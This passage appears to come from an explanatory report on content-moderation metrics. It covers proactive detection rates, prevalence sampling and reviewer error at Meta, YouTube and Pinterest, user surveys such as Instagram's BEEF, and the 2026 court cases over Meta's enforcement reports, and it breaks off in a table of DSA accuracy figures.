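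CCDH also examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. But total comments in the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the abusive share rose only from about 1.1% to 1.4%. Meta had also begun to recommend more political content. It questioned the report's conclusions and pointed to its own data, in which the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025.

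An Australian royal commission on antisemitism examined the same change in July 2026. Information Age reported that data presented there showed a 79% drop in the hateful content Meta had acted on. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, agreed that the number was roughly right but would not say whether the switch to user reports explained the whole drop. The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reported that no major platform could use its own figures to show whether antisemitism on its service was becoming more or less common.

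According to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*, Good told the commission that removing violating content before anyone viewed it was "the gold standard", though it risked removing innocent posts. The proactive rate doesn't measure whether Meta meets that standard, because a post that Meta removes after a million views still counts as proactive if no viewer reported it.

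Meta still publishes the proactive detection rate for individual policy areas, but the key takeaways in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, give precision and prevalence instead. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This implies that nearly 13 million were removed only after a report. The figures don't show how many scam ads were never removed.

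Meta's proactive detection rate includes anything the company found before a user reported it, even if a human reviewer found it. YouTube's nearest equivalent, 93.7% in early 2023, covers only videos that automated flagging detected first, so readers can't use the two percentages to rank the companies.

### Who has to find the violations

The proactive rate helps to judge how much a company relies on its users to find violations. Rosen wrote that in 2016 the vast majority of Facebook's removals started with a user report. The later rise to 97% reflects a real investment in software, though fewer complaints may also have contributed. It also means that many posts came down without a victim having to read and report them first.

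The proactive detection rate matters most for offences that the audience is unlikely to report, such as the exchange of child abuse images between offenders. A low rate for these offences would suggest that the company relies on complaints, which are rare, while a high rate would show only that it does some searching of its own.

When a company also publishes its takedown count, readers can calculate how many of the removed items the company found first and how many users reported first, as in the table for India. These two numbers are more useful than the percentage because they show whether a rising rate comes from more detection or from fewer removals after complaints.

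## How is prevalence estimated, and what does the figure leave out?

Unlike those two numbers, prevalence includes violations that nobody found, because the company estimates it from a sample of everything users view. Facebook (2019) compared this with air-quality testing, in which regulators measure what share of the air is nitrogen dioxide. In its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), Meta recommends prevalence as the best answer to "How safe is the platform?"

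### From a sample of views to a percentage

Meta estimates prevalence as the share of sampled views that went to violating content, according to its web page *Prevalence* (2025). It counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Reviewers label the content behind each sampled view as violating or not. They check the whole post, even if the viewer saw only part of it.

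Meta samples views rather than posts, so popular posts count more. A threat viewed 10,000 times is far more likely to enter the sample than one viewed once, and a threat that nobody saw can't enter it at all.

Suppose the invented company, whose true prevalence is 0.05%, samples 100,000 of its billion views, and its reviewers make no mistakes. They should find about 50 violating views, but by chance they could easily find 40 or 60. The standard formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

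Margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of violating views and *n* is the number of views sampled. The margin is about 0.014 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 0.036% to 0.064%. If the company repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true figure.

Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin of error. Meta publishes ranges as narrow as 0.07–0.08%, which would require over a million labelled views in a simple random sample. Companies therefore often use stratified sampling, dividing views into categories and sampling more heavily from those where violations are likely. If violations were more common in Facebook Groups than in the main feed, for example, Meta would sample Groups more heavily.

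### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube's version of prevalence is the violative view rate, the estimated share of video views that went to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube calculates it. Barnett, an MIT statistician whom Google paid for the assessment, endorsed the method but did not examine the underlying data or the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

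A classifier gives videos risk scores. YouTube uses these scores to sort views into four risk groups, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet, and samples thousands of views a day. Barnett illustrates this with a hypothetical population and a daily sample of 4,000 views. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Barnett's numbers.

| Group | Share of all views | Violating share within group | Views sampled | Violating views expected in sample | Contribution to overall rate |
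|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 6 | 0.05% |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 13 | 0.05% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 1 | 0.01% |
| All views | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | about 24 | 0.20% |

About 0.6% of the sampled views are of violating videos, three times the true rate, because YouTube deliberately sampled risky videos more heavily. To correct for this, it multiplies the violating share of views in each group of videos by that group's share of all views, then adds the results to get 0.20%.

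One day's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging 91 days gives a quarterly margin of error of about 0.01 points, which matches the margins YouTube reported for late 2020 and early 2021.

YouTube still samples the lowest-risk group, so it can find violations there that the classifier missed. If it does, it moves more of its sample to that group, since it revises the allocation every day using the previous 90 days' results. A poor classifier would therefore make the estimate less precise but not systematically too low.

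When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16–0.18%, over 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. By early 2023 it had fallen to 0.08–0.10%. The comparison with 2017 is slightly uneven because the early figures covered only the last 28 days of each quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. That difference alone seems unlikely to account for a 70% fall.

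YouTube publishes a single rate for nearly all its rules, excluding spam and live broadcasts, whereas Meta gives separate figures for different rules. A combined rate could stay level while views of hateful videos doubled and views of pornographic ones fell. Readers also can't use these figures to rank the two companies, because their rules differ and they count views differently. YouTube counts a view when someone watches a video for any length of time, while Facebook counts one when a post appears on the screen.

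### Violations too rare to measure

For the rarest violations, even a large sample may contain no examples. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at a large social network. The researchers, all at Facebook, were estimating the share of violating items among those that software had not already removed. The network had hundreds of policies and could get only about 1,000 new labels a day for each. Some violations made up as little as one item in 100,000, so on many days reviewers found none.

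Pooling 30 days of labels would give about 30,000. In a simple random sample of that size, the expected number of violations with a true rate of 0.001% is 0.3. Finding none wouldn't show that the rate was zero, because even a true rate of 0.012% would produce a sample with no violations about one time in 40. The network therefore reported an upper limit for rare violations, a figure the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

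Torabi and colleagues found that the usual way of calculating this limit, which repeatedly resamples the labelled items, fails when none of those items is a violation, because every resample also contains none. Their alternative groups items by classifier score and estimates a violation rate for each group. It first adds the equivalent of one imaginary violation and one imaginary non-violating item, spread across the groups, so that a sample with no violations can't produce an estimate of zero.

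An upper limit partly reflects how much labelling a company did. If the invented company labelled ten times as many items, it could report a much lower limit for a rare violation without removing anything. Meta gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, which means at most about four in 10,000 views were of such content, and possibly far fewer. Meta also warns that small changes in these limits may not reflect any real change.

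### What reviewers' mistakes do to a small percentage

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which views are sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the invented company's reviewers miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 0.02% of innocent views, or one in 5,000. In the sample of 100,000, they catch 40 of the 50 violating views and wrongly flag about 20 innocent ones. The measured rate is 0.06% instead of 0.05%, and a third of the flagged views are innocent. Even a tiny rate of wrongful flags matters because there are about 2,000 innocent views for every violating one.

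| What changes | Violating views caught | Innocent views flagged | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Reviewers learn to catch every violation | 50 | 20 | 0.07% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag twice as many views | 40 | 40 | 0.08% |
| True prevalence halves | 20 | 20 | 0.04% |

In the second and third cases, the measured rate rises even though users see the same content as before. In the last case, true prevalence falls by half, but measured prevalence falls by only a third.

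A larger sample wouldn't correct the estimate. With 10 million sampled views, the interval would narrow to about 0.0585–0.0615%, which excludes the true value of 0.05%. Google acknowledges that YouTube's intervals don't account for reviewer quality.

A company that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct the estimate with a formula from medical screening, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

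True prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of violations that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of innocent views they wrongly flag. For the invented company, this gives (0.06% − 0.02%) ÷ (80% − 0.02%), or 0.05%. However, *f* is hard to measure. If reviewers wrongly flag one innocent view in 5,000, experts would have to recheck tens of thousands of innocent views to estimate *f* with any confidence.

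As another safeguard, Meta may have two reviewers label each view, with a third to settle disagreements. If their mistakes were independent, this would eliminate nearly all the wrongly flagged views in the example and cut missed violations from 20% to about 10%. But reviewers with the same training are likely to misread the same ambiguous post, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

Pinterest's experience suggests that labelling can be a bigger problem than sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which uses a large language model to label sampled posts every day. In many policy areas, label quality and shifts in what people post about cause more of the day-to-day variation in the estimate than sampling error does. When label quality is the main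 problem, adding more labels doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy. Pinterest tracks the model's error rates but prefers not to use them to adjust its main figure, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The same system greatly weakens the argument that prevalence is too expensive to measure. Dobi and colleagues report that the model costs about 95% less than human review per thousand labels, handles over a million items a day, and comes within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy.

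### What prevalence does better

Despite these difficulties, prevalence is the strongest of the standard figures. A company would not lower it by hiding the report button or deleting thousands of copies of an advert that nobody saw. Slow removal raises the figure, because it includes every view before removal.

Because prevalence is weighted by exposure, a company can also lower it by catching popular posts early. Suppose 100 of the posts the invented company missed received 200,000 of the 500,000 violating views. If it had removed those 100 before anyone saw them, prevalence would have fallen from 0.05% to 0.03%, while recall would have risen from 4.5% to 5%. Prevalence reflects the benefit to viewers much better than recall does, although 19,000 violating posts would still be up.

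Meta's method assumes that harm is proportional to views. Within a category, a view of a mild insult therefore counts as much as a view of a death threat, and the target's view of a bullying post counts as much as a stranger's. In 2019, the independent experts Facebook had commissioned suggested taking seriousness into account. Facebook replied that it would be hard to build a valid measure that worked across types of violation and countries. Prevalence also doesn't show how many people saw a violation, or how often.

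Bullying is particularly hard to label. When Meta first published figures on its prevalence in November 2021, Davis and Bhattacharyya stressed that context is critical (*Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, 2021). A reviewer who sees one sampled comment may not know that it refers to a classmate's humiliation the day before.

### The company decides what counts as a violation

A company can lower its prevalence figure by allowing more kinds of content. If insults accounted for half of the violating views on the invented platform and the company stopped banning them, prevalence would fall from 0.05% to 0.025%, although users would still see the same posts.

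YouTube has documented a small change in the opposite direction. It tightened its policy on online gambling in March 2025, according to its *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the company's figures, records that the stricter policy slightly increased the violative view rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* also states that the rate is expected to rise if the rules expand to cover new types of content. A company that tightens its rules can therefore look worse on this measure than one that leaves them unchanged.

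Companies can avoid this problem by labelling the same sample under both the old rule and the new one. Pinterest similarly keeps a record of each version of its policies and periodically relabels old samples to keep its figures comparable.

### Meta's figures since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports. It also loosened some rules, including the one on hate speech, which it renamed "Hateful Conduct". Other things being equal, less proactive searching should raise prevalence, and looser rules should lower it.

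Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of spinning the changes as a victory in its first report after making them. In that report, Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up about 0.09% of Facebook views, up roughly 40% in one quarter. The rate has since risen much further.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
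|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
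| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published rate roughly tripled in six quarters, but Meta's explanations don't show how much of the increase users experienced. Some of it was real, by Meta's account. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's increase to the company's effort to make fewer mistakes, and announced measures to limit the increase. But *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the next increase mainly to how reviewers labelled the samples.

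Meta had given a similar explanation before the rule changes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training, not to an increase in such content. This is plausible, as the example of the invented company's reviewers shows. But if better-trained reviewers found violations that others had missed, the earlier published figures were too low. Neither summary gives corrected figures for earlier quarters, so readers can't tell how actual prevalence changed.

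The nudity figures raise the same problem. On Instagram, the rate rose from 0.06–0.07% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth, which Meta again attributed to reviewer training and workflows. On Facebook, it fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the fall to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI tools to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If those tools label posts differently from human reviewers, part of this change could be due to measurement too.

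The other published changes are less dramatic. Meta attributed the slight rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook in early 2025 to a spike in March. The rate rose again in the third quarter, when the labelling changed. On Instagram, violent and graphic content rose from 0.09–0.10% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta also attributed this rise to real-world events.

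Meta's statement that hate speech prevalence stayed stable throughout 2025 is hard to interpret because its hate speech rule had changed. Some posts that counted as hate speech in 2024 were now permitted, so prevalence could have risen under the old rule while staying stable under the new one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of targeted hate in comments to American lawmakers rose more than fourfold, according to Ynetnews, although the sample had grown considerably. Meta could settle the question by labelling its 2025 samples under the 2024 rule.

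### Countries, messages and rules outside the figure

A global average can hide a serious local problem. Suppose one country accounts for 1% of the invented platform's views, and 1% of those views are of violating posts. If prevalence is 0.04% everywhere else, the global figure is still 0.05%, even though prevalence in that country is 25 times as high.

In 2019 Facebook told its expert group that its stratified sampling might make it unfeasible to publish prevalence for separate populations. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest can do this. The company stores each sampled post's view count by country, so one global sample can produce an estimate for every country. Estimates for small countries are less precise. A simple random sample of 100,000 views would include about 1,000 from the country in the example, giving an interval of roughly 0.4–1.6%, which is wide but would be enough to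 reveal the problem.

Meta samples content in multiple languages and is confident that the result represents the whole world, but it acknowledges that it enforces its rules in many more languages than it measures. Violations could become much more common in an unsampled language without affecting the published figure.

Meta's sample also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. It covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, though not all of them for every type of violation. If 10% of the invented platform's views were outside the sample and had a prevalence of 0.5%, overall prevalence would be about 0.095%, nearly double the measured 0.05%.

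Prevalence also does not measure whether a company follows its own policy on recommendations. YouTube aims to recommend "borderline" videos less often, even though they do not break its Community Guidelines. The violative view rate would not rise even if YouTube's software recommended these videos to millions of people.

Many rules have no published prevalence estimate. A third-party dataset, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, lists about 16 policy areas in the company's reports but records prevalence figures for only five of them on Facebook. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three services that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Meta was still publishing it in 2026, and YouTube's enforcement report includes the violative view rate. Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for over a year but keeps the levels for sensitive policies confidential.

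Even where a company publishes prevalence, readers can't use it to work out how many violating posts the company missed. The 2019 expert group asked Facebook to estimate the share of posts that broke the rules, and to report its removals as a proportion of all violations, a measure close to recall. Facebook replied that a sample of views was unsuitable for this. A few posts receive most of the views, so any estimate of the number of little-seen posts would be very imprecise. The sample would also miss posts that nobody viewed, and might miss posts that Facebook removed quickly. A reliable estimate would require a separate labelling programme, which Facebook considered interesting but not a priority.

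### Did enforcement cause the fall?

Rosen credited improved AI systems with a significant portion of the drop in hate speech prevalence on Facebook up to 2021. That may be right, but the trend alone can't prove it. The comparison began in the third quarter of 2020, during an American presidential campaign, and people may have posted less hate speech once the election was over. Meta blamed events for the increase in violent content in 2026, and events can also lower prevalence.

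Growth in harmless viewing has a similar effect. If the invented platform introduced a popular feed of cookery videos and total views doubled to 2 billion, prevalence would fall from 0.05% to 0.025% even though the number of violating views stayed at 500,000.

A randomised test could separate enforcement from these other causes. The company would apply a new detection tool to the feeds of a random half of its users and compare prevalence between the two halves over the same weeks. An election or a new video feed would affect both groups, so a difference too large to be chance would be due to the tool. Because violations are rare, the test needs many labels. To reduce the labelling, Dobi and colleagues propose using a labelled random sample to estimate how likely a post with a given risk score is to break a rule, then applying those probabilities to the much larger number of views in the experiment.

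## Why do users report far more harm than prevalence figures suggest?

Prevalence is a share of views, but people use a platform for hours at a time and may view thousands of posts in a week. On the invented platform, where one view in 2,000 goes to a violating post, someone who views 2,000 posts a week will meet one violating post on average. Some people will meet none and others several. If every view carries the same risk, the share of users who meet at least one is:

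Share of users = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is prevalence and *n* is the number of posts each user views. With a prevalence of 0.05% and 2,000 views a week, the result is 63%. The company could truthfully report that 99.95% of views are free of violations, even though nearly two-thirds of its users see at least one violation in a given week.

The share of users who see a violating post depends heavily on how much they use the platform. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 10% of people who view 200 posts in a week would see at least one violating post, compared with over 99% of people who view 10,000. If every user spent twice as long on the platform, they would see twice as many violating posts, but prevalence would stay the same.

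### Who sees the violating posts

In practice, some users see much more violating content than others. Recommendation software shows people more of what they have engaged with before, and the target of a bullying campaign sees far more of the bullying than a stranger does. In the table, prevalence stays at 0.05% and every user has 2,000 views a week, but the distribution of violating views among users changes.

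| How violating views are spread | Users who see at least one in a week | Average number those users see |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10% of users receive 90% of them | 19% | 5 |
| 1% of users receive 90% of them | 11% | 10 |
| 1% of users receive all of them | 1% | 100 |

When violations are concentrated, fewer people see them, but those people see far more. In the last row, a survey would find that only 1% of users had seen a violation, but that figure doesn't show how many each of them saw. Prevalence can't show which row is closest to a real platform. A survey of users can help, especially if it also asks how often they saw violations.

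### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram ran such a survey in the summer of 2021, when Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director, was a consultant to its well-being team. In documents prepared for the US Senate, Bejar (2023) wrote that the team created the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) to help employees understand what was going wrong for users.

Meta (2024) describes how the survey worked in internal slides that later became a court exhibit. Researchers asked a random sample of users about five issues each, chosen at random from a list of 22. For each issue, people could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. Anyone who reported a recent problem might get follow-up questions about where it happened, how often, and whether they felt supported by Instagram.

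The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the sample size at almost 240,000 people, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives 270,000 responses. Either would mean an average of more than 50,000 answers per question, so chance error should be small for users as a whole, though larger for a single age group.

The figure for unwanted sexual advances below comes from Tansa, and the others come from the slides.

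| Experience in the last seven days | Group | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Saw someone bully another person | Aged 22–26 | 31.1% |
| Saw someone bully another person | Aged 45 and over | 10.6% |
| Was the target of bullying | Boys aged 13–15 | 14.4% |
| Was the target of bullying | Girls aged 13–15 | 8.6% |
| Received an unwanted sexual advance | Aged 13–15 | 13% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | Girls aged 13–15 | 27.4% |
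| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | Boys aged 13–15 | 14.6% |

The slides also report that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the past week. The 22 issues included seeing too many adverts and the app freezing, so this isn't the share of users who suffered harm. But each person was asked about only five issues, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%.

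Meta's closest published figure for bullying on Instagram, for July to September 2021, was five or six views in every 10,000, according to Davis and Bhattacharyya. That is compatible with the survey's 31.1%. If exposure were even and each person viewed about 680 items a week, or fewer than 100 a day, 31.1% of people would see bullying in a week at that prevalence. This doesn't prove that Meta's estimate was right, but the survey result alone can't prove it wrong.

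Arithmetic can't reconcile the survey's figures for unwanted sexual advances with Meta's enforcement report, because most of these experiences happened in direct messages, which Meta's prevalence sample excludes. Of the people who had received an advance in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened there. The advances also came overwhelmingly from strangers (93.8%), so few were misunderstandings between friends.

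Meta's sampling was better able to capture self-harm content. Among survey respondents who, in the past week, had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to on Instagram, 31.9% had seen it in their feed or in Stories and 12.6% in comments.

The survey also had a control group of users from whom Instagram had withheld the well-being team's recent changes. Users who had received the changes were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images. They also had less trouble posting and more concerns about data privacy, but no other differences were significant. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. The survey therefore showed, as takedown counts and proactive rates could not, that half a year of work had made little difference that users noticed on the other issues tested.

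### Perceptions and rules

Meta replies that surveys and prevalence measure different things. A Wall Street Journal article, *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that the two conflict, since the company used both. Stone added that the survey had not defined unwanted advances precisely. In 2026, court filings revealed that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images. Panchbhai's *Meta Survey Finds 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Receiving Unwanted* reports Stone's response that the figure came from a survey of experiences in 2021, not from an analysis of posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted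 Nude* (2026).

The wording of the questions partly supports Meta. BEEF counted people as targets of bullying if someone had insulted them, disrespected them or left them out. Being left out of a group chat can make a 14-year-old miserable, but it's hard to see what a moderator should delete. The nudity question covered any sexual image a person didn't want to see, including images that Meta's rules allow. Headlines described teenagers as "receiving" nude images, but the question asked only what people had seen.

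Memory errors also inflate weekly figures, because people often place an older event within the past week, particularly if it upset them. Other errors lower the figures. Someone who quit Instagram because of harassment can't appear in a survey of Instagram users, and people may scroll past a violation without remembering it.

Meta's reply is less convincing for another of its surveys, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, or TRIPS. The BEEF slides describe TRIPS as focused on experiences that violate Meta's policies, so Meta can't dismiss it as a survey about adverts and hurt feelings, although respondents still had to judge for themselves what counted as discrimination. According to a complaint by 33 states, quoted by Social Media Today, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said in the survey that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.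 The complaint contrasted this with Meta's published figure of 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000. But that rate would be enough to reach 19.3% of users if every user viewed only about 200 items.

In the Journal's account, Bejar argued instead that the gap showed Meta's definitions were off, and that Instagram needed to let people report experiences such as unwanted advances in their own terms. That is a reasonable criticism of the rules, but it's a separate charge from failing to enforce them, because a company could enforce a narrow rule on bullying perfectly and still have many bullied users.

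Meta could have found out how much of the gap came from its definitions. Its researchers planned to match survey answers with records of each person's Instagram use, including their total views. They could also have sampled what respondents viewed that week and had reviewers label it under the written rules. If people who reported bullying had mostly seen insults that the rules permit, Meta's definitions would explain the gap. If they had seen many violations, but no more than prevalence predicted for their number of views, the gap would come from multiplying a low rate by many views. A higher number would suggest either that violations were concentrated among these users or that the published estimate was too low.

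### Surveys by outsiders

Mosseri testified that Meta doesn't generally share its survey results, so outsiders have to run their own surveys. After Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the campaign group UltraViolet surveyed 7,000 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) reports that 66% had seen harmful content in their feeds, over a quarter had been direct targets of hate or harassment, and 72% saw more hate aimed at protected groups than before.

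These results are weak evidence about Meta's users in general. The sample was large but unrepresentative, since most respondents were women or LGBTQ people, whom the new rules may well have affected more than others. Asking people after a much-publicised change whether things have got worse also encourages them to say yes. The survey is better evidence that many people in these groups felt less safe. Meta's stable prevalence figure for hate speech neither confirms nor refutes that.

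A stronger design would ask a representative panel the same questions at regular intervals, so researchers could compare answers before and after a change. The Neely Social Media Index, run at the University of Southern California, does this with American adults across many platforms. Researchers can use it to see which services leave more people with bad experiences, but they can't see the posts behind the answers, so they can't tell whether those posts broke a rule.

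### What the New Mexico jury and judge decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about risks to children, and the gap between Meta's public and internal figures became part of the case. On 24 March 2026, a jury found Meta liable under the state's Unfair Practices Act, with civil penalties of $375 million.

That sum came from 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count one violation for each person under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of young people affected, not a count of false statements, and the verdict doesn't establish that any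 prevalence figure was wrong.

The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, addressed the enforcement reports more directly in August 2026, after a second trial, held without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He found the reports "insufficient" to disclose the risks to young users or to correct misrepresentations Meta had made elsewhere. Demonstrations in court had also shown that the reports were hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the site that holds them, and app users had to go through a menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines.

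The judgment relies partly on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness who testified that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" instead of how common those problems really are. That is a fair description of the takedown count and the proactive rate, but less so of the prevalence figure, which also covers violations that Meta hasn't detected.

A better objection appears elsewhere in the judgment, which quotes an internal Meta presentation from June 2023: "Teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". "Integrity" is the industry's word for this kind of safety work. If teenagers do have worse experiences, a parent who relied on a single prevalence figure for all ages would underestimate what a teenager was likely to see.

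Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to show users in New Mexico a regular banner linking to its transparency site and other pages. Meta must also give teenagers an easy way to report unwanted sexual advances, much as Bejar had urged. The judgment doesn't name BEEF or require Meta to survey its users or publish the results. The judge also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor, whose proposed standards the court considered extremely vague.

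One order does require a new enforcement figure. At least once a year, Meta must tell the state and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material, meaning images not already in databases of known material. It must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of a five-year period.

The order doesn't define that rate. If it means recall, someone would have to estimate how much new abuse material Meta fails to find, which is very difficult for something so rare and so often shared in private. If it means the proactive rate, Meta could meet the target simply because users reported less. It's also unclear whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points, so from a baseline of 60%, the target could be 63% or 65%.

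### The states' case against the enforcement reports

Other states attacked the enforcement reports themselves. Tennessee's complaint alleged that Meta published them to create a "façade" of safety by advertising how rarely users encountered violations. The 33-state complaint argued that the reports helped create a "net impression" that harmful content was not prevalent on Meta's platforms, according to Business Insider.

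This argument could hold even if the published numbers are accurate. Like Haugen's complaint about the proactive rate, it is strongest as an allegation of omission. The states' version is in some ways harder to answer because prevalence, unlike the proactive rate, measures what users see, so readers have more reason to treat it as a measure of their own risk. But Business Insider noted that the complaint called the internal surveys "rigorous" and said little about their methods. A fair comparison would also have had to explain that a share of views and a share of users can differ enormously even when both are correct.

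Four of the states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Bejar testified that internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026). Meta settled with those four and dozens of other states in the trial's second week, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (2026). The judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day. Meta could pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

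California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised that the deal would bring "real transparency". The main points in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) are daily time limits for teenagers, blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents. None of them concerns user surveys or enforcement reports.

The parties settled, so the Oakland trial produced no verdict on whether accurate prevalence figures had misled the public. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing each prevalence figure with an estimate of how many users see at least one violation in a week, and a separate estimate for teenagers.

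## What do reported accuracy and appeal figures show about mistakes?

A company that moderates content can mistakenly leave up a post that breaks a rule or remove one that doesn't. Its own records don't show either kind of mistake, because software logs a wrongful deletion like any other, and a violation that nobody noticed has no entry. To find mistakes, someone has to recheck a sample of posts against the rules.

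Evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, depend on that second look, unlike operational metrics such as takedown counts. Davy compares operational metrics to official crime statistics, which omit unreported crimes. Researchers call these missing crimes the "dark figure" and estimate them by asking people whether they have been victims. A platform is better placed to estimate what it missed, because it holds every post and can sample them at any time.

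### What the DSA requires

The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Davy calls this the only evaluation metric in the Act's basic reporting rules and considers what companies have published under it essentially meaningless.

The European Commission's template adds precision and recall to the accuracy figures, and the largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Companies can choose whether to report the accuracy of their human reviewers.

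Under the template, companies report all three figures "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall also depends on the violations that the software did not remove. If the invented company tested only its 1,000 removed posts, its recall would be 100% no matter how many violations it had missed, and its accuracy and precision would both be 90%. A company therefore has to include some posts that stayed up, and the result depends heavily on which ones it picks.

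### Why high accuracy is easy

On the invented platform, only 20,000 of 10 million posts break a rule. The table shows how accuracy would change if the company became much better at catching them.

| What the company achieves | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 0% | – | 99.80% |
| Present performance | 4.5% | 90% | 99.81% |
| Catches half of all violations | 50% | 90% | 99.89% |
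| Catches nine in ten | 90% | 90% | 99.96% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy of a company that does nothing is only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of a perfect one. Every accuracy in the table is 1.00 when rounded to two decimal places.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1.7 million news-site comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They built a filter that deleted any comment containing one of ten words. Of the comments it deleted, 58% were toxic, and it caught 33% of all toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. Since 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that deleted nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

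### The figures for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from those figures, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
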